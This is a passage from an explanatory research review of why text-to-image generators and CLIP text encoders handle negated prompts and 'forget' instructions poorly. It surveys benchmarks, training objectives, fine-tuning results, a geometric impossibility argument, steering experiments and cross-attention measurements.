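| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |

The two exceptions were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the test. They probably scored better on negation because they are weak at drawing what the prompt names. A cup of any other colour satisfies a prompt for a cup that is not red, so a model that often gets colours wrong will satisfy many negated prompts by accident. Elfatairy and colleagues also warn against ranking models by the size of their drop, because a model that rarely draws what users request starts with a low score and has less room to fall.

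Some prompts combined up to four statements, and accuracy fell steeply as the number grew. With two positive and two negated statements, no configuration got more than 8.4% of its pictures right. Long prompts are therefore hard with or without negation. But in prompts that mixed positive and negated statements, the negated ones were 1.3 to 2.0 times as likely to fail. Prompt length can't explain this difference, because both kinds of statement were in the same prompt.

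Colour showed the largest effect. Accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts that requested a colour to 31.3% for those that excluded one. The scoring rule accounts for some of this gap. If two colours scored almost equally well on an object, the software counted both as present, which helped positive statements pass and made negated ones fail. A cup with red and white stripes could pass as "a red cup" and fail as "a non-red cup".

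Negation barely changed the scores for distance, which were 45.8% for positive statements and 43.2% for negated ones, but this does not mean the models handled negation well. The benchmark treats "near" and "far from" as exact opposites and uses them about equally often. A model that ignored the phrase would therefore satisfy about half of the prompts of either kind, minus those where an object was missing. The observed scores are close to that, so the models may have had hardly any control over distance even without negation.

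Depth went slightly the other way, from 41.7% for positive statements to 44.0% for negated ones. But the scoring rule favoured negation here, because when the software couldn't tell which object was in front, it failed positive statements and passed negated ones. More than half of the negated depth statements that passed did so for this reason.

Elfatairy and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Of 280,067 failed statements, 41.5% failed because the picture showed the property or relation that the prompt excluded. The rest included missing objects, extra objects and positive statements that the picture contradicted. The benchmark contains as many negated statements as positive ones, so the failures to exclude a property or relation amount to about 49% of all negated statements in the test.

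### The missing "a cup"

The benchmark has no prompt that asks for "a cup" without mentioning colour, as Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge. Readers therefore can't tell from their results whether telling a model to exclude a colour works better or worse than not mentioning the colour.

Comparing "a non-red cup" with "a red cup" can't show whether the exclusion helped or did harm, because that depends on how often the plain prompt "a cup" gives a red one. Suppose half the pictures for "a non-red cup" show a red cup. If only a tenth of the pictures for "a cup" do, naming the colour made red cups more common. If half the pictures for "non-red strawberries" show red ones, but nearly all the pictures for "strawberries" do, the exclusion worked about half the time.

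The colour results hint that naming an excluded colour influences the picture. Generators drew the right object in the right colour for 85% of the positive prompts, so missing objects can explain only a minority of the failures on negated prompts. The excluded colour was therefore probably present in more than half of the pictures for negated prompts. If its name had no influence, generators would have to draw that colour by default in more than half of the cases.

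That is more likely than the benchmark's even spread of ten colours over 79 kinds of object suggests, because the language model that chose the combinations tended to choose plausible ones, and an object's usual colour is plausible. The lenient rule for similar colours adds more uncertainty. The colour results therefore also suggest that naming something makes it more likely to appear, but they are weaker evidence than the results from OverReal's blanked-out prompts.

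### Which kinds of negation fail most

A still larger benchmark, Gautam and colleagues' T2I-NSI, covers whole objects as well as properties and relations. A language model wrote 759,869 pairs of prompts about 5,082 objects. In one pair, the positive prompt describes an ambulance on a rural road, and the negated prompt specifies that there is no ambulance. Three open-weights models generated images for about 152,000 of these pairs. Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the wording of the prompts differed.

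Software then gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the target concept. With $R^+$ as the score for the positive prompt and $R^-$ as the score for the negated one, the *negation sensitivity index* is

$$\text{NSI}=R^+-R^- .$$

A generator would score 1 if it always drew the concept on request and never drew it after a negation, and 0 if it drew it equally often in both cases. The three models scored 0.038 (FLUX.2), 0.031 (Qwen-Image-2512) and 0.020 (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo). The best proprietary systems reached about 0.09.

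An index near zero can mean that the concept appears in both pictures or in neither. Gautam and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs into six classes, treating scores of 0.7 or more as high and 0.3 or less as low.

| Class | $R^+$ | $R^-$ | Share of pairs, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | high | low | 0.03–0.29% |
| Always present | high | high | 13.0–16.9% |
| Partly suppressed | high | in between | 9.2–12.5% |
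| Always absent | low | low | 0.2–0.3% |
| Inverse | low | high | 0.00% |
| Weakly rendered | not high | any other score | 71.8–74.2% |

Inversion, where the concept appears only when the prompt excludes it, occurred in five of about 456,000 cases. However, fewer than 1% of the pairs scored low enough on the positive prompt to meet the threshold for inversion. When Gautam and colleagues compared scores without using the classes, 4% to 8% of the pairs scored at least 0.1 higher on the negated prompt than on the positive one.

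The rarity of inversion is also consistent with the pink elephant effect. Inversion means that "no horse" produces horses when a request for a horse doesn't. The pink elephant effect means only that "no horse" produces more horses than a prompt that never mentions them, which is what Huang and colleagues found.

T2I-NSI also separates three ways of expressing a negation in English. The scores are the negation sensitivity index for each.

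| Form | Example | FLUX.2 | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word with the opposite meaning | "dirty" for "clean" | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| A prefix or suffix | "unlit" | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| A separate negating word | "no streetlights" | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

All three models did best with opposites, such as "dirty". This word names something that the generator can draw, and captions use it to describe pictures, so a model can get it right without handling negation. Unlearning instructions are most like "no streetlights", since "forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" also names only the thing to exclude. Every model scored lower on negated relations, such as "not on the table", than on negated objects or properties.

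These differences are small, and some may come from the scoring software, which recognises some things more reliably than others. But the order of the three forms stayed the same when Gautam and colleagues changed which pairs they included.

### What people saw in the pictures

Gautam and colleagues asked nine people to check a sample of the pictures. The main part of the study covered 300 prompt pairs, with pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. Three people rated each picture. The target concept was visible in 87.3% of the pictures from negated prompts.

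This is well above OverReal's 34% to 64%, even though both benchmarks tested recent open-weights models. One likely reason is that many of T2I-NSI's targets are natural parts of the scene or even its main subject, unlike a horse in a bathroom. One prompt describes the Abusir Pyramids, in Egypt, as hidden from view, and a recognisable picture of that is hard to draw without showing a pyramid. T2I-NSI has no version of its prompts that leaves the target unmentioned, so nobody knows how many of the targets counted in the 87.3% would have appeared anyway.

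The software gave a similar overall figure of 85.3%, but this agreement depends on counting the concept as visible when its score is at least 0.5, a cutoff that Gautam and colleagues chose after looking at the data. At the original cutoff, the software counted 0.5% of cases as successes, where the generator drew the concept on request and left it out after the negation, while people counted 6.2%.

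People and software agreed even less about individual pairs. They assigned the same class in 42% of cases, with the two leftover classes merged into one. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Most of the disagreement came from the 60% of pairs that people placed in the "always present" class, most of which the software had put in a leftover class.

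A person would therefore probably see the concept in both pictures several times more often than the 13% to 17% in the "always present" row. The success rates in the table are probably too low as well. The class shares describe where the software's scores fall relative to two thresholds that Gautam and colleagues set by hand.

Another limit is that the human raters agreed only weakly overall, mainly because one of the three groups used the scale inconsistently. The other two groups were fairly consistent. The conclusion that the concept appeared in most pictures is therefore safer than any exact percentage.

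### Why absence is hard to score

When Gautam and colleagues used CLIP as the only scorer, it detected almost no difference between positive and negated prompts, with an index of at most 0.0036 for the open-weights models. One reason is that the pictures were similar, since most still contained the concept. The other is that CLIP's scores hardly vary. The middle 80% of scores lay between 0.58 and 0.63 for both positive and negated prompts. Removing one lamp from a village scene may therefore barely change a CLIP score.

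The main version of the index uses the median of scores from CLIP and two other models, one that answers questions about the picture and one that searches it for objects. Using the median limits the influence of any single faulty scorer, but a scorer whose scores are always near 0.6 often supplies the median.

Suppose a lamp appears in the first picture but not in the second. In this invented example, the question-answering model's score falls from 0.95 to 0.05, CLIP's score goes from 0.61 to 0.60, and the object detector's score is an uninformative 0.40 both times. The median falls from 0.61 to 0.40, so the index is only 0.21 even though the lamp was completely removed. The first picture's median is also below the 0.7 needed for "high", so the pair counts as weakly rendered. This helps explain why nearly three quarters of all pairs ended up in that class.

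In the actual data, only the question-answering model's average score changed much after a negation, falling by 0.09 to 0.16. CLIP's fell by at most 0.004, and the object detector's changed by no more than 0.011 in either direction. The low published index therefore understates how much the generators responded to negation, although people's ratings confirm that the response was usually too weak to remove the concept.

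Zhang and colleagues' image test relied only on CLIP similarity, which changed very little. CLIP's insensitivity also makes this result weaker evidence that the instruction failed than it seems. Their example pictures and the much larger tests of negated prompts are better evidence.

CLIP can also give the wrong picture a higher score. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that the same generator made from the same negated prompt, where only one picture in each pair contained the excluded object. They scored each picture against the full prompt. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, was higher for the picture with the excluded object in 75% of the pairs. A picture of a horse in a bathroom resembles a prompt that mentions a horse, even if the prompt includes the words "no horse". VQAScore, which uses a model to judge whether the picture matches the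 prompt, was higher for the wrong picture in only 5% of the pairs.

A developer who used CLIPScore to choose between two versions of a generator could therefore pick the one that is worse at leaving things out.

Models that answer questions about pictures also have trouble with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight of them as judges on 600 pictures that people had labelled. All eight agreed less with people when the question contained the negation ("is the bench non-wooden?") than when the question was positive and the right answer was "no" ("is the bench wooden?"). One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changed its answer only 41% of the time when the question changed to its opposite.

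T2I-NSI and NegT2IBench both avoid this problem by checking whether the concept is present and then applying the negation with a simple rule. On NegT2IBench, the resulting verdicts agreed with people's majority opinion with a kappa of 0.72. People also found negated statements harder to judge, with all three raters agreeing on 88% of the positive statements but only 70% of the negated ones. For some pictures, then, it will be uncertain whether the exclusion succeeded, however good the scorer is.

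### What finished pictures reveal about causes

These tests show that wording affects the picture, because each one changes a few words and keeps the rest fixed. They provide much less evidence about why "no horse" leads to a horse, because several causes could produce that result. The text encoder might produce nearly the same vectors for "no horse" and "a horse". It might produce clearly different vectors that the image network never learned to use. Or the prompt might favour a horse only slightly, and classifier-free guidance might amplify that effect.

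Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large use the same text encoders, yet Medium drew the excluded object in 34% of the pictures generated from OverReal's negated prompts and Large in 64%. The difference must therefore come from the image network, its training, or the sampling settings. This shows that what happens after encoding can matter a great deal, though the encoders may still contribute to the failures that both models share.

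Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a language model trained on ordinary prose, yet it still drew the excluded object 64% of the time. Using a text encoder trained on more examples of words like "no" is evidently not enough to make the image model follow them reliably.

Most other comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the models differ in several ways at once. FLUX.2-klein-9B and Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ in their encoders, image networks, training data, resolution and number of denoising steps. Even when Elfatairy and colleagues replaced only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, they ran the two versions at different guidance scales.

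Part of the pattern could also have a simple explanation that doesn't involve negation. Developers have worked to make generators draw everything a prompt names, and a generator that does this more reliably will also draw more of the things a prompt says to leave out. FLUX.2-klein-9B fits this explanation because it had one of the best scores on positive statements and the worst on negated ones. FLUX.2-dev fits less well because it scored better than FLUX.2-klein-9B on both. To find where the word "no" loses its effect, researchers have to look inside the model, starting with the vectors that leave the text encoder.

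## What the text encoder keeps of a "forget" instruction

If "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" has any effect on the encoded prompt, the prompt should look less like a description of van Gogh than it would without that sentence. Zhang and colleagues turned this expectation into a test. For each concept $c$, they encoded a short reference text $p_c$, such as "a photo of" the concept, and required that

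$$\cos\big(E(p_{\text{unl}}),E(p_c)\big)<\cos\big(E(p_{\text{base}}),E(p_c)\big).$$

Here $E$ is the text encoder, $p_{\text{unl}}$ is the prompt with the unlearning instruction, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the prompt without it. The cosine is the CLIP similarity of two texts, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

They ran the test on ten concepts, using the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The instruction lowered the similarity by a mean of 0.045 and a median of 0.034. On average, the prompts met the criterion, which requires only a lower value.

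Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the encoder had not suppressed the concepts, for two reasons. Similarity to the reference text stayed high, at about the level of the repeat control, which only restates the concept. Deleting words from the unlearning prompt also showed that the concept's name affected similarity far more than the instruction did. Deleting the name lowered similarity by 0.241 on average, while deleting words such as "forget" and "anything" gave a mean of −0.027.

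### How far the scores support this conclusion

The 0.045 drop can be compared with the drop from deleting the concept's name, a comparison the test on finished images lacked. If both averages cover the same ten concepts, the similarity is 0.045 + 0.241 = 0.286 lower for a prompt without the name than for the baseline prompt. The instruction produced about 16% of that drop, and some of the 16% may come from making the prompt longer.

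The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether −0.027 is a "drop", like the 0.241, or a plain change. A negative drop would mean that the similarity rose slightly when the instruction words were removed, so those words had been lowering it. A negative change would mean the opposite. Either way, the instruction words had about a ninth as much effect as the name.

The deletion test is also flawed because the unlearning prompt contains both an instruction to forget the concept and a request for it, so deleting every mention removes the request too. A large fall would be unsurprising even for an encoder that handles "forget" well. Deleting only the first mention would show more directly whether "forget anything about van Gogh" moves the prompt towards the painter or away from him.

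Most of the argument therefore depends on the repeat control. If restating the concept lowers the similarity as much as forbidding it does, the word "forget" has no special effect on the similarity score. Zhang and colleagues show the control's values only in a chart and call them comparable.

But two vectors can be equally similar to a third and still differ a great deal from each other. Suppose that the unlearning prompt and the repeat control each have a similarity of 0.8 to the reference text. Their similarity to each other could then be anything from 1 down to

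$$2\times 0.8^2-1=0.28 .$$

The instruction could have changed the vector considerably in directions that this score doesn't measure. Comparing the two prompts' vectors directly would have revealed such a change.

The score also reduces each text to one vector, whereas the image network receives 77. Both mentions of van Gogh come after "forget", so CLIP's causal mask allows the instruction to influence the vectors for his name. The same is true of the padding tokens, which also carry information about the concept. The instruction might change these vectors in a way that affects the image network's output but hardly changes the single vector used for the score. It might also shift that single vector while leaving the vectors for the name almost intact.

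A high similarity score also can't show by itself that the encoder failed. The criterion assumes that a good encoding of "forget van Gogh" would lie far from that of "a photo of van Gogh", but a good encoder might keep van Gogh in the vector and add a marker for exclusion, as it might keep the glasses in "a man without glasses". There is other evidence that CLIP handles negation badly, and much of the problem comes from how OpenAI trained it.

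### What CLIP's training rewards

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, set out the objective by which CLIP learned to match images with captions:

1. Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions. The original CLIP used 32,768 pairs per batch.
2. Encode each image and each caption as a single vector.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $S_{jk}$ between every image $j$ and every caption $k$. This gives an $N\times N$ table with the correct pairs on the diagonal.
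4. Turn the similarities into probabilities, and adjust both encoders to make the correct pairs more probable.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest similarity. The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption.

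An encoder can match images to captions very well without using the word "not". If a batch contains a dog on a lawn, a red car and a crowded beach, the nouns are enough to match every caption. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that "not" matters only when the same batch contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", which rarely happens. The paper describes the result as a *bag of words*, meaning that the encoder relies on a caption's content words and makes little use of how they relate to each other.

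Even when such a pair occurs, the penalty is tiny. An encoder that drops "not" gives the two captions the same vector, so each of the two dog pictures matches both captions equally well. The correct caption gets a probability of one half, which gives a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ per picture. Averaged over all 32,768 images in the batch, these two losses add about 0.00004 to the first term of the loss.

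Purely negative captions create a further problem. "An image without a turtle" is true of almost every other picture in the batch, but the training objective counts only the picture paired with the caption as correct. An encoder that understood the caption would match it with thousands of pictures, and the objective would penalise this correct reading with a higher loss. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty when they wrote negated captions for training in *Is CLIP ideal?*

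### How often captions contain negation

The encoder has few chances to learn what "no" means from captions. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted negation words such as "no", "not" and "without" in three public image-caption datasets.

| Collection | Captions | Captions with negation | Share of captions | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 414 million | 2.91 million | 0.70% | 0.08% |
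| DataComp-1B | 1.38 billion | 10.4 million | 0.75% | 0.09% |
| LAION-2B | 2.08 billion | 19.3 million | 0.93% | 0.10% |

Researchers used these collections to train OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP. OpenAI has not released the captions it used to train the encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.5, so the table is only indirect evidence about that encoder. But the shares are similar across all three collections, and web captions are probably much alike whoever collects them. The counts don't include the word "forget", which is presumably even rarer.

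Although 0.7% is a small share, a batch of 32,768 captions still contains about 230 with a negation. The bigger problem is what those negations refer to. In the examples that Park and colleagues show, the caption for a picture of ribs promises that the cook will "NOT fail", and another picture illustrates how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". Neither negation describes something missing from the picture, so the encoder can't learn from them that "without glasses" means a face with no glasses on it.

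### NegBench

Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples, to measure how well CLIP and related models handle negation. In the multiple-choice test, the model gets a picture and four sentences, and its answer is the sentence whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

One picture shows a person but no fork, and the encoder has to match it to one of four sentences. The correct sentence is that there is a person but no fork. The other three are that there is a fork but no person, that there is a fork, and that there is no person. An encoder that relies on content words will tend to choose the last sentence, because it is the only one that mentions a person without also mentioning a fork.

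OpenAI's CLIP was correct 39% of the time on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, where guessing would give 25%. Most of the other models scored close to 25%. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters in the image encoder, did no better.

The overall score hides a sharper result. On another collection, VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct sentence was a positive statement and only 3% of the time when it was a negative one. Random guessing would do much better than 3%. The encoder was consistently choosing wrong sentences, typically ones that denied an object in plain view, and that is what one would expect if "not" had very little influence on the vector. (An appendix to the paper gives CLIP's overall accuracy on COCO as 16%, and Alhamoud and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.)

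NegBench also has a retrieval test, in which the model searches for a picture that fits a caption. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a statement that an object was absent, the share of searches with the right picture among the top five fell from 54.8% to 48.0%. This result is less informative because the rest of the caption still describes the picture, so a model can find it without using the negation. Sammani and colleagues add that several pictures in the collection may fit the same negated caption, and the benchmark counts all but one of them as wrong.

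The problem seems to lie more with the text encoder than with the image encoder. LLaVA, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, did far better on the multiple-choice questions. However, *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 models that answer questions about pictures still did much worse on negated questions.

### Retraining with captions that exclude something

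If CLIP handles negation badly because of its training, better captions should help. Park and colleagues tested this by using two methods to create 229,000 such captions for existing photographs.

For 147,000 captions, a language model was given the original and named an object that could plausibly be in the scene but wasn't mentioned. A second model checked the photograph to make sure the object was absent, and the first model then added its absence to the caption. For the other 82,000, they started with questions about photographs to which the answer was "no", such as whether an animal was swimming, and had the language model add that answer to the caption. This gave them negated actions and properties as well as missing objects.

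They then fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on these pairs with the usual contrastive objective and called the result NegationCLIP. They left the image encoder unchanged, which kept the new text vectors compatible with systems built on the old ones.

Two image-text matching tests measured the effect. In VALSE, the model chooses between a statement that an object is present and one that it is absent. In NegRefCOCOg, it chooses between two parts of a photograph given a description such as "a man not riding an elephant". Guessing gives 50% on both. The table shows results for ViT-L/14, the size of CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The middle column shows a control model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on the same photographs with their original captions.

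| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on original captions | NegationCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALSE | 66.9% | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| NegRefCOCOg | 57.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |

NegationCLIP did best, but on VALSE more than half of its gain also appeared in the control, so part of the improvement came from further training on this kind of photograph. The share varied between models, and for a smaller version of CLIP, training on the original captions lowered the VALSE score. NegRefCOCOg has only 440 questions. CLIP answered 252 correctly and NegationCLIP 277, which is a real but modest gain.

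The model kept its general ability. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising 1,000 kinds of object, was 73.9%, compared with 73.4% before. On a harder test, it had to decide whether each of 40 descriptions of a face, such as "wearing glasses", was true of a photograph. Its accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 60.8% for CLIP and 50% for guessing. Some of the descriptions, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion, which limits any model's score. When Park and colleagues put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion, the pictures also reflected the negations in prompts more often.

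The number of negated captions can't fully explain CLIP's weakness, because LAION-400M contains about 13 times as many as Park and colleagues made. Their captions made up a much larger share of the training set, and the negations in them described the pictures.

Alhamoud and colleagues worked on a larger scale, adding tens of millions of synthetic captions to a collection of about ten million images. Fine-tuning CLIP on the collection's original captions lowered its multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39.2% to 34.7%, while fine-tuning with negated captions raised it to 47.3%. Accuracy reached 54.4% when they added a second objective that gives the model one correct caption and three closely related wrong ones for each picture, a contrast that ordinary batches almost never contain.

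But ordinary retrieval was worse with the second objective (54.2%) than without it (58.5%). Even the best of these versions of CLIP still chose the wrong sentence nearly half the time. More and better training might eliminate these errors, but some researchers think CLIP's design makes that impossible.

### Whether one vector can represent negation

Kang and colleagues argue that training cannot make a model like CLIP handle both ordinary descriptions and negation correctly, because no arrangement of its vectors can represent both. They assume that the model represents each image and each text by one vector of length 1 and compares them only by cosine similarity. They also assume ideal encoders, which can point each vector in any direction. The objects they consider are mutually exclusive, and there are no more of them than the space has dimensions.

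Write $\mathbf{u}_x$ for the vector of a picture of object $x$, $\mathbf{v}_x$ for the vector of its name, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_x$ for the vector of "no $x$". In this notation, Kang and colleagues require that

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_x<\bar{\mathbf{v}}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_y,$$

$$\mathbf{u}_x\cdot\bar{\mathbf{v}}_x<\mathbf{u}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_y,$$

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}}_x\cdot\bar{\mathbf{v}}_y>\mathbf{v}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_y.$$

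"No lamp" should be less similar to "lamp" than to any other text. A picture of a lamp should match "no lamp" worse than it matches any other text. "No lamp" should also be more similar to "no chair" than "lamp" is to "chair", because many pictures contain neither object.

The proof starts with the $M$ objects spread evenly, so that any two have a similarity of $-1/(M-1)$. Three objects, for example, would point 120 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.5. The goal is then to place "no lamp" as close as possible to all the other objects and as far as possible from the lamp. Since evenly spread vectors add up to zero, the best position is directly opposite the lamp, at $-\mathbf{u}_x$.

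This breaks the third requirement. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "no lamp" and "no chair" are exactly as dissimilar as "lamp" and "chair". Worse, "no lamp" is more similar to "chair" than to "no chair".

The argument has a gap. The opposite position is the best one for the particular score that the proof maximises, but the three requirements don't force an encoder to use it. Suppose that all negated texts share one extra direction $\mathbf{n}$, at right angles to every object, and that

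$$\bar{\mathbf{v}}_x=-0.6\,\mathbf{v}_x+0.8\,\mathbf{n}.$$

This vector also has length 1. The similarities below are for three objects, with each picture in the same position as the name of what it shows.

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| "lamp" and "no lamp" | −0.60 |
| "lamp" and "chair" | −0.50 |
| "chair" and "no lamp" | 0.30 |
| "no lamp" and "no chair" | 0.46 |

All three requirements now hold, and a picture of a lamp still matches "lamp" perfectly. The proof therefore does not rule out a shared direction for negation, because it does not cover that case.

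With 1,000 objects instead of three, however, a picture of a chair has a similarity of 0.0006 to the true description "no lamp" and −0.001 to the false description "lamp". The true description scores higher, but the difference is so small that slight errors in a real encoder would outweigh it. Kang and colleagues may therefore be right that single vectors represent negation poorly, even though their proof doesn't establish that single vectors can't represent it.

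Their remedy keeps a vector for every word and every patch of the image, and a small network scores the resulting table of similarities. When trained on COCO photographs, the method raised accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 41.5% to 48.6%. A version trained on synthetic images scored 38.8%, slightly worse than plain CLIP. The gain doesn't show that CLIP's own vector for "no" is useful, because the method replaces the entries for function words, including "no", "not" and "without", with fixed codes.

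### A direction for negation inside CLIP

The extra direction in this example is hypothetical, but Sammani and colleagues report that CLIP contains something like it. They took 4,000 captions from COCO and had a language model write a negated version of each, with varied wording. They ran all the captions through CLIP's text encoder and recorded the vector at the end-of-text token after each layer.

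A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, was trained at each layer to separate the original captions from the negated ones. By the fourth layer, it was right on at least 99% of unseen captions in all three sizes of CLIP tested. No classifier could do this if negated captions had the same vectors as their originals.

The classifier's weights define a direction $\mathbf{w}$ that leads from plain captions towards negated ones. Sammani and colleagues scaled it to length 1 and pushed the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at each layer along it while the encoder was processing a negated query:

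$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The best strength was $\alpha=0.13$, and larger values made the results worse. The test searched 25,000 photographs using 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. A vision-language model judged whether the top result fitted the description and lacked the excluded thing.

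This steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3% without changing CLIP's weights. A version of CLIP that Alhamoud's team had fine-tuned on millions of negated captions reached 53.1%. Sammani and colleagues say that steering beat all the alternatives, but when they used two smaller models as judges, the fine-tuned version was slightly ahead on the top result. On ten queries about unusual scenes, steering raised the number of correct top results from six to eight.

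The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The classifier can separate the two groups by detecting words like "no" or "without", which even a bag of words preserves, without determining whether the caption excludes the cashier or the shopping cart.

The search results are better evidence, since a signal showing only that something is negated should not help to find supermarkets without cashiers. Steering acts at every layer, so later layers may combine the added direction with the object the query excludes. Steering queries that contain no negation would be a useful control. If pushing "a kitchen with a fridge" along the direction produced kitchens without fridges, the direction itself would work as a negation. If it had little effect, the direction would be strengthening a link between "no" and "fridge" that the encoder had already made. Sammani and colleagues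 report neither this control nor a comparison with a random direction.

### What would reconcile the two findings

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kang and colleagues ask whether an ideal encoder could express negation correctly through the similarity of its final vectors, while Sammani and colleagues ask whether the real encoder represents negation anywhere internally. An encoder could represent negation clearly inside and still produce final vectors whose similarities hardly depend on it. Sammani and colleagues themselves list the geometry of single vectors among the reasons for CLIP's weakness.

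NegBench's analysis of the vectors is consistent with this account. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirming and 24 negating sentences for each object and plotted the sentences' vectors along the directions in which the vectors varied most. In CLIP, the two groups overlapped, whereas a text-only encoder arranged the sentences along two clear axes, one for the object and one for negation. A classifier may still be able to separate CLIP's overlapping groups, because it can use a direction with too little variation to appear in the plot.

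The negation direction can also be too strong. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, separated negated sentences from affirming ones but put "no lamp" and "no chair" in almost the same place. In the example with three objects, this corresponds to $\mathbf{n}$ making up nearly the whole vector, so that what the text excludes barely affects it. A useful encoding needs to represent both the negation and what is negated at a reasonable strength.

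A separate direction for "forget" could also explain the average fall in similarity of 0.045 that Zhang and colleagues measured and dismissed as an effect of rephrasing. Suppose that "forget" adds a component at right angles to the concept and that this component makes up 0.3 of the vector's length. The similarity to "a photo of van Gogh" is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}\approx 0.954$, so a starting value of 0.9 would fall by about 0.04. Their explanation may still be right, because the repeat control gave a similar score. But the size of the fall doesn't rule out a clear marker, and nobody has yet run a classifier like Sammani and colleagues' on prompts that say "forget".

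Such a test would need to check more than whether the word "forget" is present. One prompt could tell the model to forget van Gogh and paint like Monet, and another to forget Monet and paint like van Gogh. Both contain the same words, so only an encoder that connects "forget" with the right name would produce a usable difference between them. Researchers could train a classifier on some pairs of painters and see whether it identifies the forbidden one in new pairs.

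The classifier should also be run on all 77 of the encoder's output vectors. Kang and colleagues' argument applies to single vectors compared by cosine similarity, whereas Stable Diffusion's image network reads the whole sequence through matrices learned in its own training. If the classifier failed on the full sequence, a likely cause of the failed instructions would be that the encoder doesn't connect "forget" with the painter's name. If it succeeded, the encoder would be passing on which painter the user had excluded, and the image network would be failing to act on that information.

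## What the image network does with the encoded instruction

Even if the encoder linked "forget" to the right painter, the instruction would work only if the image network then drew something else. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the instruction can affect the image only through cross-attention, so Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from image regions to the target concept's name and whether an unlearning instruction reduced it.

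### The attention that a forbidden name receives

For each denoising step $s$, they took the U-Net's attention weights $A_s(q,i)$, where $q$ is an image region and $i$ is a token of the prompt, and combined them across the network's layers. For a set of tokens $T$, such as those that spell the concept's name, the *attention mass* is

$$m_T(s)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{q=1}^{R}\left(\sum_{i\in T}A_s(q,i)\right),$$

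where $R$ is the number of regions. Each region's weights add up to one, so a mass of 0.1 means that the regions give those tokens a tenth of their attention on average. Averaging over all $S$ steps gives one number per prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call the AUC, for "area under the curve":

$$\text{AUC}(T)=\frac{m_T(1)+m_T(2)+\dots+m_T(S)}{S}.$$

Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUC for the concept's name and for instruction words such as "forget" and "anything". Adding the unlearning instruction lowered the name's AUC by a mean of 0.0041 and a median of 0.0025. The paper describes the attention to the instruction words as "non-trivial". Zhang and colleagues infer that the instruction reaches the image network but doesn't reliably override the link between the concept's name and its appearance.

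### Why a fall of 0.0041 is hard to interpret

Whether this fall is small depends on how much attention the name had to begin with. If a region spread its attention evenly over all 77 tokens, each token would get about 0.013, and a one-token name such as "panda" would lose nearly a third of its share. If the name started at 0.2, it would lose only 2%. Zhang and colleagues state that the fall is small compared with the concept's total, but they show the total only in a chart.

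The fall may also come from adding words to the prompt, regardless of what "forget" means. CLIP's encoder always outputs 77 vectors, so the added sentence replaces padding tokens. If its words attract more attention than the padding did, the remaining tokens must get less. In an invented example, the name contributes 8 units to the softmax denominator and all the other tokens contribute 92, so the name's share is 8/100, or 0.08. If the new words add 5 units more than the padding they replaced, the share falls to 8/105, or about 0.076. That drop is about as large as the reported one, and any sentence of similar length could produce it.

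Repetition has the opposite effect. The template names the concept twice, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they counted both mentions. If they did, and the second mention added another 8 units, the name's share in this example would rise to 16/113, or about 0.14. A slight fall would then be striking, since each mention would get only about half of what the single mention got before. If they counted only one mention, dilution is the simpler explanation. Comparing the template with the repeat control would separate the effect of "forget" from that of repetition, but they report the change only relative to the baseline.

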